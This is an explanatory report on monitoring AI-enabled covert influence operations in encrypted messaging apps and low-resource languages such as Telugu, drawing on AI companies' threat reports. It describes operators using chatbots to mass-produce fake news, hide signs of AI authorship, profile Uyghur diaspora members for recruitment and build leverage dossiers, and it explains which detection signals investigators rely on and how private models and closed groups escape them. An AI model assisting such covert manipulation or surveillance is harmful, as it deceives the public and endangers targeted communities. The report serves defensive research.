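# Monitoring AI-enabled influence in closed messaging apps and minority-language communities

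## What is being monitored, and who can see it

Monitoring AI-enabled influence means finding people who use artificial intelligence to sway public opinion covertly. AI, social media and messaging companies look for them on their own services, while researchers, journalists and governments look from outside. The work is hardest where conversations are private or where few of the people monitoring them read the language. WhatsApp has more than two billion users and Telegram more than 900 million, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Identifying Solutions to Protect Information Integrity on Private Messaging Platforms* (2026). In many regions, these apps are the main source of news, rather than the open web.

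An influence operation is an effort to shape opinion or political outcomes, usually while hiding who is behind it. Definitions differ on whether the hiding is required. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, treats it as essential. In its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), an operation counts as covert because the people running it do not reveal who they are or what they want. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) treats concealment as typical but not required. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) counts any deliberate attempt by a "threat actor" to sway opinion and decisions. The difference affects cases such as Russian state media. Anthropic included among its influence cases four people who used its Claude models to write for outlets like Sputnik, although Sputnik is openly owned by the Russian state. They disguised the route of a claim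 by passing it through a chain of outlets until it looked independently confirmed.

An influence operation can spread true information. A firm that pays for a hundred fake citizens to repeat a true statistic is running one, but a man who forwards a false cure to his cousins because he believes in it is not. Fact-checkers mostly deal with misinformation, which Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, define as false or misleading information, whatever the sharer intends. A fact-check can therefore show that a message is false without showing whether anyone organised its spread.

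An operation is AI-enabled if its operators use AI at any stage, whether to plan, write, translate, create images or run accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes operators who combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and who may use different models for different steps. The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 used ChatGPT to write posts promoting a self-described expert community, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. A tool that looked only for AI-written text might have caught the promotional posts but missed the institute. The label is also becoming less useful for telling operations apart. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, concluded in its fourth report on foreign manipulation (2026) that AI text, audio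 and video had moved from experiment to routine use.

A minority language is one that a minority of people in a given place speak, so the label depends on the place. Mandarin is a minority language in Australia and the official language of China. Many of its Australian speakers belong to a diaspora, a population living outside the country that they or their ancestors came from. Some influence operations target diasporas specifically. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of Chinese origin that targeted overseas Chinese. There is plenty of Chinese text to train AI tools on, so the app that people use is more likely to hinder a monitor in Sydney than the language they write.

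A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for training AI systems, however many people speak it. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that used the term and found no agreed meaning. Some papers used it for languages with few native speakers or linguists and others for languages lacking basic software, but the most common criterion was a shortage of data, especially labelled data. For monitoring, the shortage of labelled data matters most, because a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories such as harmful or harmless) learns from examples that people have sorted by hand.

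Telugu is the standard example of a low-resource language with many speakers. Canada's AI safety institute, in its contribution to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), ranks it 18th in the world by number of speakers, most of them in the Indian states of Andhra Pradesh and Telangana. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) classes it as low-resource and cites a 2024 test of three language models in 44 languages, in which the models scored more than 30 per cent worse in Telugu than in their best language. The gap may well be smaller in current models. Telugu is also difficult for models of any age because people online often mix it with English and Hindi words and switch between scripts, sometimes in one message.

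### Three kinds of closure

A closed platform is a service whose conversations outsiders cannot search or read, because of encryption, private groups or the owner's rules. Closed platforms differ in whom they shut out. The Atlantic Council (2023), an American think tank, chose Telegram, WeChat and WhatsApp for its study of messaging apps because their designs and policies differ so much.

WhatsApp's private chats use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipients can read a message, and the company cannot. The Forum on Information and Democracy lists this as the default for everything on WhatsApp except its broadcast channels and its metadata, the record of who wrote to whom and when. An encrypted WhatsApp group can hold 1,024 people, and a "community" can link 100 groups. Any group member can copy a message and pass it on, and outside researchers depend on members doing so.

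Tencent, which owns WeChat, can read messages on the app, but the public cannot. *Should We Chat?* (2023), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirms that WeChat has no end-to-end encryption. Citizen Lab's earlier *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) includes a small test from January 2017 in which WeChat censored a politically sensitive image that a user with a China-registered account tried to send to a group chat. Screening the image required access to the group, so Tencent could in principle search private groups for covert operations. It is doubtful that anyone outside China would hear about the results, since Tencent answers to a government whose own supporters may be running the operations. Citizen Lab also notes that WeChat complies with data requests from Chinese authorities. Telegram can likewise read messages in private groups that the public cannot see, because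 it uses end-to-end encryption only for calls and one-to-one "secret chats".

Public channels inside messaging apps are hardly closed. Telegram channels can broadcast to unlimited audiences. When WhatsApp introduced its own Channels in 2023, it described a one-way broadcast tool with a searchable directory and, by default, no end-to-end encryption. It also said that its servers would keep a channel's history for no more than 30 days, so researchers who start late may no longer be able to see older posts. European law also treats channels differently from private messages. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026), Channels passed the threshold of 45 million users in the EU, so Meta, which owns WhatsApp, must assess risks such as electoral manipulation on Channels. These rules do not cover private messaging. When a follower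 copies a channel post into a family group, regulators and researchers cannot see how it spreads there.

Any claim about monitoring "WhatsApp" or "Telegram" therefore has to specify the feature.

### Production, distribution, reception

Investigators can observe an influence operation when someone makes the content, when accounts spread it, or when people receive it. Different parties can see each stage, and none sees the whole operation.

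At the production stage, if the operators use an AI company's service, the company holds their prompts and the model's answers. Anthropic's investigators point out that social media sites usually encounter an operation once its content is circulating, whereas they themselves may encounter it while the operators are still choosing targets and drafting material. They also say that they lose visibility once the operation goes live and then depend on public sources and other companies.

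At the distribution stage, the platform sees when accounts were created, how they log in and whether they act together, and it reports its results as numbers of accounts. Meta's removals in early 2025, for example, included a single network of 658 Facebook accounts and 14 Pages, according to The Hacker News, a security news site. At the reception stage, people see a message and its sender, but seldom anything that would reveal a network. The Forum on Information and Democracy describes fabricated users who join many groups, post the same content and support one another's claims. Other members rarely question them because they trust the group. A suspicious member can forward a message to a tipline, an account on a messaging app that collects doubtful messages for fact-checking. *Private Messaging Apps Allow Misinformation to Flourish Unchecked, Report Finds*, an article in The Quint, describes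 a New York University survey of app users in nine countries, in which only 7 per cent had used a tipline, although nearly 83 per cent thought the option would be useful.

A case becomes strong when an investigator can connect two of these points. OpenAI matched text from its own logs to live posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and could then estimate how many people had seen them. This matching only works if investigators can find the posts, and they cannot search private WhatsApp groups for them. Even on public platforms, they may not find every source. Anthropic had the scripts and output of an operator in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news in Bengali, and it found matching videos, but it could not identify all the channels that had published them.

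### One invented campaign in two versions

In a hypothetical campaign, a consultancy secretly paid by a foreign government wants voters in Andhra Pradesh to believe that officials will rig the next state election.

In the English version, its staff ask a commercial chatbot for 300 posts in the voices of worried local voters and publish them through 60 fake accounts on X. The chatbot company holds the prompts, and its systems look for bulk requests for posts from invented people. (Anthropic banned a real operator in Kenya who requested tweets in batches of exactly 50 and told Claude to make them look spontaneous.) X holds the account records, which perhaps show that all sixty accounts were created in one week and post in a coordinated pattern. A journalist who notices an odd phrase can search for it and find the other copies, and the chatbot company can compare them with its own output. Ordinary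 readers may notice that the voters all sound alike and can say so in a reply that others will see. They might all still miss the campaign, but each can see some evidence of it.

In the Telugu version, the staff use an open-weight model, an AI model whose files anyone can download and run out of its developer's sight. They have a native speaker tidy the 300 messages and post them in WhatsApp groups from 60 phone numbers. Nobody outside the consultancy sees the messages being produced. WhatsApp cannot read them, though it may notice 60 new numbers joining many groups. Journalists and AI companies have no posts to search. Outside the consultancy, only the group members see the rumour, and it reaches them from what looks like a neighbour's number. If one of them sends it to a tipline, the fact-checker has to read Telugu and will get less help from software than with an English message. In *Automatic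 Fact-checking in English and Telugu* (2025), language models verified claims better in English than in Telugu. Even a correct verdict on the rigging rumour would not lead to the consultancy.

Something close to the private-model half of this has happened. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user also had it edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT and that the wider programme ran AI models on its own machines. CyberScoop, a security news site, named DeepSeek as one of those models. If the user had not asked for help with the reports, OpenAI would have seen only the refused request.

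The invented versions differ in model, app and language. With a private model, no AI company can see the messages being written. The encrypted app prevents outsiders from seeing how the messages spread and limits what the app company can see. Telugu doesn't block anyone's view, but it reduces the number of people and tools able to judge what they see. Changing any one of these would restore some visibility. If the consultancy had written its Telugu messages with a commercial chatbot, the AI company would have the prompts on its servers even though WhatsApp encrypted the messages, and the Bengali case shows that an AI company can catch an operation in a language other than English. If the consultancy had used the private model but posted on X, X could still see sixty suspicious accounts.

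### The unknown denominator

Nobody knows how often operators choose the hidden combination, because the total number of operations includes those that nobody found. This problem affects every kind of evidence on the subject. It also makes it impossible to calculate a monitoring method's coverage, which is the share of real operations of a given kind that the method would detect.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes nine influence operations, but it doesn't show what share of the operations on its service these represent. The report would look the same whether operators had run ten in that period or 900. Nor are the nine a full count of what the company found, since it chose cases that were notable and novel and warns that they are not typical. At least two of them began with outside tips, one from the investigators of the All Eyes on Wagner project and one from OpenAI, which suggests that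 the company's own systems missed some operations.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. In principle, the same method can estimate the number of influence operations. If an AI company finds 20 operations, a platform finds 30, and 6 appear on both lists, the AI company has found a fifth of the platform's cases. If it finds a fifth of all operations, there were about 100. The estimate requires the lists to be independent and every operation to have some chance of appearing on each. Companies share tips and technical indicators, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The Telugu campaign fails the second condition because it used a private model and could not have appeared on the AI company's list.

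Proportions have the same problem. The EEAS attributed 29 per cent of incidents to Russia and 6 per cent to China. Those shares cover only the incidents that investigators documented, so a government that worked mainly through private groups would look less active than it was.

How much an analyst can learn from a lack of reports therefore depends on coverage. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone ran an operation in Telugu WhatsApp groups last year, and no report of one appears. If the available methods would catch nine in ten such operations, she should lower her estimate to about 9 per cent. If they would catch one in fifty, she should lower it only to 49.5 per cent. Poor visibility is a reason for uncertainty about those groups, but it is not evidence that anyone has targeted them, so she should not raise her estimate either.

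## What AI companies' threat reports cover

AI companies publish threat-intelligence reports on some of the misuse they find on their own services. OpenAI and Anthropic describe this misuse case by case, and they published a total of 16 influence cases from February to September 2026.

### How investigators build a case

Some cases begin with a pattern in prompts or accounts. Planning a campaign, picking targets and drafting posts all leave traces that Anthropic trains its systems to detect. It doesn't publish a list of these traces, but its cases suggest some of them. A program in Bangladesh requested the same quantities of fake news every time it ran. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so Iranian officials used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and registered with foreign phone numbers. They then told Claude where they worked. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting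 AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese but asked for English comments in the voices of ordinary Americans. They also had ChatGPT polish a work report on building Facebook personas that would last.

These signals probably carry over well from one language to another. A script that keeps requesting 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts looks as odd in Bengali as in English. But judging whether the stories are false takes someone who knows the country, and neither company reports how many of its investigators read Bengali or any other language.

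Other cases begin with a tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation, No Bell, that the company began investigating after a lead from Meta. Someone probably in Russia was using ChatGPT to write articles about African politics. Many of them appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in the university's library or in Norway's national research database. His author photo also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian legal networking site.

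AI companies also share tips with each other. Anthropic found its Kenyan case after OpenAI told it that previously banned users were active again. In 2025, Anthropic's report on one operation allowed OpenAI to recognise the people behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. They had moved from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's.

Investigators then look for the model's output in public. An exact match is strong evidence, because two strangers are unlikely to write the same comment word for word. Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly. Operators sometimes edit the text before posting it. In an operation that OpenAI named Trolling Stone, users in several countries wrote in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. One published article was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, but somebody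 had removed the em dashes. A No Bell operator also removed the em dashes from an article on a Ghanaian site and left the sentences garbled.

Operators who rewrite text more heavily may still be identifiable from their websites. Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The agency had registered the domains within a ten-week period and run all the sites on the same infrastructure. On 11 September 2025, the sites published near-identical articles on Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, with the tone adjusted for different regions. Operators who work through WhatsApp groups don't need websites, so they don't leave this kind of evidence.

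Investigators need other clues to identify the people responsible, and some of these are linguistic. The website of the International Burke Institute, the fake expert community, referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans had called that government the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light". According to OpenAI, the operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign in their posts that they were Russian, so this clue appeared only in text that they had produced some other way. Wider use of AI translation will presumably make such slips rarer.

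Clients are harder to identify when commercial firms run influence operations. LKM's sites took different political sides in different countries. Their Congo coverage generally favoured the Congolese government, but Anthropic could not establish who was paying. Anthropic traced an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The platform combined census data and millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and ran about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site, *Malaysia Pulse*. In Kenya, the operator who praised the energy minister also promoted retail brands with the same template, putting a link in every fifth post. Anthropic never identified that operator.

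Finally, the company bans the accounts, adds the patterns to its detection systems and passes indicators, which are details that can help others find the same operation, to other companies and sometimes to the authorities. The indicators Anthropic describes are mostly web domains, server addresses, code repositories and social media handles. WhatsApp registers people by phone number, so it could do little with most of them. A ban also does not necessarily end an operation. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian marketing firm's campaign that returned to ChatGPT within a year of OpenAI's first report on it.

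### The 16 published cases

The table lists the languages of the material operators produced, as far as the companies name them. "Own work" means the company cites its own detection or investigation. OpenAI published two more cases in October, which are discussed below.

| Case | Source | Output languages | Where it appeared | How the company found it | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone | OpenAI, February | Spanish | Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Medium, Argentine news sites | Not stated | 4, low end |
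| No Bell | OpenAI, February | English | Facebook, African news sites | Tip from Meta | 4, low end |
| Fish Food | OpenAI, February | Russian, English, Spanish | X, Telegram, websites | Not stated | 3, top end |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | OpenAI, February | Internal reports; other tools apparently made the posts | X, Pixiv, Blogspot, YouTube and others | Not stated | None |
| Data Center Bandwagon | OpenAI, June | English, Chinese | X | Not stated | 1 |
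| Tech and Tariffs | OpenAI, June | English, Chinese, Italian, Japanese | X | Not stated | 1 |
| Burke Institute | OpenAI, August | English, German | X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack, Telegram | Own work | 3, low end |
| Central African Republic | Anthropic, September | Not named | Radio, Telegram, local news outlets | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | 4 |
| LKM | Anthropic, September | About 20 | Fake news sites, X | Own work | 2 |
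| Malaysia | Anthropic, September | Not named | X, YouTube, a fake news site | Own work | 2 |
| Russian state media | Anthropic, September | Russian, Spanish, English | Telegram, X, state news outlets, television | Own work | None |
| Iranian state bodies | Anthropic, September | Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish, English | Eitaa, Bale, Rubika, Telegram, X and others | Own work | 3 |
| Bangladesh | Anthropic, September | Bengali | Facebook, YouTube, TikTok | Own work | 3 |
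| Iranian opposition network | Anthropic, September | Mostly Persian | Telegram, Instagram, X, television, radio | Own work | 2 |
| Kenya | Anthropic, September | Not named | X | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | Anthropic, September | Not named | X and other platforms | Own work | 3 |

In at least ten of the 16 cases, operators used the companies' models to produce material in languages other than English. The Central African case is almost certainly an eleventh, since the country's official languages are French and Sango. The languages the companies name mostly have tens of millions of speakers, and the companies don't list LKM's 20 or so. Smaller languages may be rare in the reports because operators have little interest in them or because the companies are worse at spotting operations in them, and the published cases don't show which.

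Three cases came from outside tips by Meta, All Eyes on Wagner and OpenAI. Anthropic says it found seven of its nine cases itself. OpenAI doesn't explain how it found five of its seven. It may have detected them itself, or tips may have played a larger part than the table suggests.

Only one case clearly extended into private chats. An Iranian opposition network had Claude run a clone of a real activist's Telegram account and talk to his contacts, and Anthropic could see the conversations because its own model was taking part. Investigators did not follow a post from a public page into a private group in any of the cases. Operators can also expose private chats by pasting them into a model, as a Chinese surveillance operation did with material from more than 100 WhatsApp groups.

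These counts cover only the cases the companies chose to publish. Cases with plenty of public evidence are easier to write up, so operations that ended in private groups would probably be rare in the table even if they were common.

### Bangladesh, Iran and the Central African Republic

Anthropic learned a lot about how the Bangladeshi operation produced content but little about its audience. According to the company, one person in Gaibandha, a district in northern Bangladesh, rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A custom program, fake_news_3.py, requested content from Claude in the fixed batches described above. The totals were at least 1,500 headlines, 300 invented stories and 1,500 image prompts, which implies about a hundred runs of the program.

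The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style rule. Anthropic found no sign that the party had directed or paid for any of this. The operator wanted the stories to be simple enough that "even village people understand", and noted that nobody knew the news was fake. The text was saved in cloud folders and converted to audio and video, and a second script scheduled the YouTube uploads weeks or months ahead. The operator also planned livestreams on Facebook and TikTok for rural viewers who could not read well.

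This conversion from text to speech is probably why Anthropic could not identify all the channels. Investigators cannot search videos for a sentence as they can search X for a comment. The videos were public, though, so a monitor who understood spoken Bengali and had the scripts could have looked for more of the channels.

The Iranian case involved three state-aligned bodies: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which works under the culture ministry; a propaganda office that ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad; and the Bina Cultural Observatory. Their staff used Claude mainly for planning. It produced doctrine manuals, fictitious personas, target lists and timetables for amplifying posts, and turned security bulletins into messages for different audiences. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the Bina operator had false claims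 attributed to research institutes such as RAND and Brookings.

The Mashhad group ran a content factory called Manjanegh (Catapult), where dozens of activists repackaged material from Iran's security services under personas with no visible link to the services. It paid for amplification on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. The operation also used Bale, Rubika and the Iranian messaging app Eitaa. Anthropic found Eitaa channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards spreading the operation's content to Persian speakers.

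Western platforms cannot see what happens inside those apps, so the discovery was useful. But it concerned channels, and Anthropic reports nothing about private groups on the same apps. Anthropic could share its indicators with Meta or X in the hope that they would remove accounts, but an Iranian messaging company is unlikely to act against Iranian state bodies.

The operation's main outlet in the Central African Republic was Radio Lengo Songo, a station that investigators at All Eyes on Wagner say the Wagner mercenary group founded in 2017. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to prepare daily material for the station. The user asked for talking points that favoured Russia and criticised France, and told Claude to remove the signs of AI writing. The station also got the material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists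 in exchange for airtime.

Claude also did office work for the user. It wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and a scoring system for staff articles. The user then asked it which employees to dismiss. The user also asked it to name real people as militants, which Anthropic believes was meant to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, and the user switched to anonymous sources. Anthropic traced the user to Politology, an influence group that grew out of Wagner and is now thought to answer to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

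Listeners could hear the broadcasts on 98.9 FM, but radio leaves no searchable text or view count. The investigation began because people outside the company were already studying Wagner in the country. Politology came up again in October, when OpenAI found evidence linking it to a Russian operation in Latin America.

### What the Breakout Scale can register

Ben Nimmo published the Breakout Scale in 2020, while he was director of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and later joined OpenAI. An analyst places an operation in one of six categories:

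- Category One: one community on one platform.
- Category Two: either several communities on one platform or several platforms without a spread to new communities.
- Category Three: several communities on several platforms.
- Category Four: mainstream news media carry the material.
- Category Five: politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
- Category Six: it leads to a policy response or a call for violence.

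Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* points out that analysts can apply the scale without measuring changes in anyone's behaviour. This is its main practical advantage, because they rarely have such measurements, but it also means that a high rating is not evidence of persuasion. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be assessed only by comparing what people did with what they would probably have done otherwise.

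In principle, the scale can cover private chats. Suppose the invented Telugu rumour about election-rigging spread from 60 WhatsApp groups to thousands. Each group might count as a community, but they would all be on one platform, so the operation would stop at Category Two however many people saw it. The audience could be very large. In a 2022 chapter for the Carnegie Endowment, João Guilherme Bastos dos Santos considered a group at WhatsApp's old limit of 256 members, each of whom forwards a message to another full group. The message could reach about 65,500 people in the first round and 16.7 million in the second. Those figures are upper limits, because real groups overlap and most people don't forward things. But even one per cent of 16.7 million is about 167,000 people, more than saw the most-viewed tweet that OpenAI reported in its February cases.

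A second difficulty is that analysts can only rate what they can find. Bastos dos Santos explains that when a WhatsApp user uploads a forwarded video to Facebook, it becomes a new post with a new identifier. An analyst can see the Facebook post but not the WhatsApp forwards that preceded it.

The Latin American operation illustrates how public coverage can raise the rating of a campaign that began in private messages. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that the operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima, Peru, in the name of the regional education authority, telling them to hold events that honoured Ukraine and mentioned the nationalist Stepan Bandera. Nobody monitoring social media would have seen the emails, but Peruvian and Polish newspapers then ran stories that matched the claim, some quoting a Polish member of the European Parliament.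 According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, its first at that level. If the same emails had only caused arguments in a few hundred parents' WhatsApp groups, the operation would have received a low rating or none.

Ratings also change when investigators learn more. In 2024 OpenAI put Stop News in Category Three because British websites appeared to have agreed to carry its material. It lowered the rating to Two after researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to place content on the sites. OpenAI's June report says that operators posted the data-centre material on multiple platforms, but rates the activity Category One, which is for a single platform.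 The report's examples are all from X, so the rating seems to reflect what investigators could document.

The scale works poorly for operations that need only a small audience. A user whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates ran about 300 fake influencer accounts against the Muslim Brotherhood. The same user wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, under the borrowed identity of a Sudanese rights group, and profiled 18 members of the European Parliament. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three because it could not confirm that it had drawn broad attention or affected policy. If the testimony had persuaded two delegations, that might have mattered more than a million views, but the rating would probably have stayed the same until somebody discovered the effect.

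*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a similar criticism. It proposes also measuring how far an operation has become part of a community and what happens in individual conversations between people and AI. These measures would suit closed groups better, since trust between members makes such groups useful to an operator, but they would require evidence from inside the groups. The older Impact-Risk Index, listed in *Impact frameworks and indicators* (2025), has the same problem. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, designed it to measure the virality and engagement of single hoaxes, and private groups don't publish figures for either.

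### Followers and reach

The February report's Fish Food case, as OpenAI named it, comes close to testing whether AI text itself attracts an audience. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with some 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably explained the difference better than the use of AI did.

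The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak. ChatGPT wrote all six tweets, so the comparison can't show whether AI text does better or worse than human writing. The operators may also have given the best tweet to the largest account. Follower numbers don't fully explain the gap in views, since the larger account had about 725 times as many followers but more than 2,600 times as many views.

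Stop News's TikTok channel had only about 1,900 followers. According to OpenAI, one video on the channel had 63,300 views and another had 87. Since both were on the same account, something else made the difference, perhaps the topic or TikTok's recommendations. Together, the two cases suggest that distribution matters more than AI authorship, but not that follower counts are always the right measure to watch.

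Bot Mutiny reports that, of the 30 covert operations OpenAI had exposed by October 2026, those that got into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. In the Iranian half of OpenAI's October report, for example, operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Their social media comments drew few likes or replies. Anthropic likewise saw the widest genuine reach where state broadcasters carried the material. In one of its Russian state-media cases, an employee used Claude for captions and voiceover scripts, and at least one piece aired in Russia.

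Some of the largest figures come from the operators and deserve little trust. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of views for one official's account, and a user asked the platform to supply a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. The Latin American operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

On WhatsApp, an influence operation depends mostly on getting into private groups. These groups have no follower counts or recommendation feeds, and people pass messages to others who already know them. In 2024 KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* quoted Nimmo as saying that AI did not solve the main problem of getting content in front of people in a credible way. Anyone who can join a group of neighbours has solved part of that problem. An operator with good Telugu text would probably achieve little without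 access to the groups, and one who already had 60 trusted members might not need AI.

### Models that run out of sight

In all 16 cases, somebody used ChatGPT or Claude, so a company held the prompts and could ban the account. This shared feature is not evidence about influence operations in general.

When an operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer has no prompts to examine and no account to close. If a cloud company runs the model for the operator, that company might be able to examine the prompts, but the developer still could not. A developer of open-weight models can therefore publish cases from its own chatbot service but not from private copies. Meta has released open-weight models and publishes reports on influence networks, but those reports start from accounts on its social platforms rather than from prompts to its models.

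The Chinese police-linked programme used such local models, according to its user's reports, which OpenAI could not confirm. In June, OpenAI said that two other Chinese operations had nevertheless used American AI to criticise American AI, and that it couldn't tell why. One possible reason is convenience, since a local model needs hardware and maintenance.

The quality of commercial AI services seems unlikely to keep influence operators on them for long, because short political posts, fake biographies and translations don't require the best model available. None of the influence cases in Anthropic's report involved its most capable Fable or Mythos models.

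Many operators use several companies' tools, so each company can see part of the work, and the companies can see more by sharing what they know. The No Bell operator asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and Stop News operators wrote scripts for other companies' video generators. The Bangladeshi operator probably sent Claude's image prompts to another model. When an operator does everything on a private model, the first evidence has to come from a platform, a recipient or somebody inside the operation.

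### Choosing what to publish

Anthropic says it publishes cases to help other developers recognise similar patterns and to give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats. But operators also read these reports, which is a good reason not to publish everything. VIGINUM found that Stop News sharply reduced its use of AI images after Meta and OpenAI wrote about them. The Chinese operators in the June report had analysed Facebook's reporting and recommendation systems in detail and planned backup accounts. A full list of the signals that led to each ban would help people like them. As a compromise in the LKM case, Anthropic printed a sample of the fake sites and made the complete list available separately.

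Selective publication also lets the companies control what the public learns about misuse of their products. OpenAI's June report concerned two campaigns that it rated Category One, the lowest on the scale. One criticised data centres for raising electricity prices, and the other had links to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. OpenAI depends on data centres and had an interest in exposing both campaigns. It acknowledged that the debate about energy prices was legitimate, and nothing suggests that the findings were wrong. But the published reports may not show what Chinese operators care about most.

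Outsiders can check some of what the companies publish. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* confirms that at least three current and former council experts appeared on the Burke Institute's website but had never heard of the institute. The VIGINUM correction came from people who examined the websites themselves. Nobody outside the companies can examine the prompts, the accounts they decided not to ban, or the cases they left out.

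The companies could publish more without teaching operators how to escape detection. They could report how many accounts they ban for influence operations each year, which languages those accounts used, and which languages their investigators can read. Readers could then give more weight to a year without a published Telugu case at a company whose investigators read Telugu than at one whose investigators don't.

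## How diaspora and exile communities are targeted

Operators who use AI against people living abroad often aim to identify critics or frighten them into silence, as well as to change opinions. Researchers use the term transnational repression for a state watching, harassing or coercing its critics and diaspora in other countries. ECNL (2026), a European legal non-profit, also includes actions by proxies for states, and lists surveillance, online harassment, disinformation and spyware among the digital tactics. At their June 2025 summit, the G7 governments recognised transnational repression as a cybersecurity risk and a threat to national sovereignty, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI is powering transnational repression*.

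Surveillance, harassment and persuasion leave different evidence. People under surveillance usually notice nothing, and investigators have no public post to find. Harassment has to reach its target, so at least one person knows about it. Persuasion is meant to change what a whole community believes, and it works better if nobody recognises it. The same operators often do all three, using what they learn from surveillance to decide whom to threaten and whom to win over.

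### From group chats to files on individuals

In one operation that Anthropic described in September 2026, surveillance led directly to private conversations. An operator working in Chinese wanted informants close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people whose homeland is Xinjiang, in north-west China. The fighters had recently joined the new Syrian army, and the Chinese government classes their units as terrorist.

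The operator used its own tools to extract messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into structured records in Chinese, matched people's identities across platforms and mapped their contacts. The resulting profiles showed who was short of money, separated from family or losing faith in the cause, and who still had relatives in Xinjiang. Those relatives are useful as leverage only to someone who can call on China's domestic security services.

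Claude then scored people by how approachable they seemed and drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, although the operator spoke no Arabic. The operator offered payment for reports on the Uyghur units. Over several days, Claude translated replies as they came in and acted as an Arabic-speaking consultant who checked the dialect, the military vocabulary and the psychology of the approach. It also formatted the results for what Anthropic suspects was a handover to a case officer. Anthropic does not say whether anyone who replied agreed to inform.

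Part of this is ordinary espionage. A government that regards a foreign armed unit as terrorist would probably look for informants near it regardless of the fighters' ethnicity. But the same operator also located Uyghur businesses in Syria and watched journalists in the wider diaspora, notably those at the *Uyghur Post*. Anthropic reports that the operator planned to attack the journalists with mass reporting, bot networks and claims that they were a foreign front, but not that it carried out the plan.

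A second Chinese operation collected material on religious communities across Asia. Its targets included senior Catholic cardinals, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Every dossier followed a template with sections for the target's activities concerning China, scandals and *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", a Communist Party term for leverage that officials can exploit. The operators also gathered birth and immigration dates and looked for floor plans of religious buildings. Using an AI assistant, a single office produced thousands of investigations a month, work that once took several teams of analysts. Anthropic does not report that anyone in the dossiers was approached, but the operators recorded leverage, which suggests that somebody might use it.

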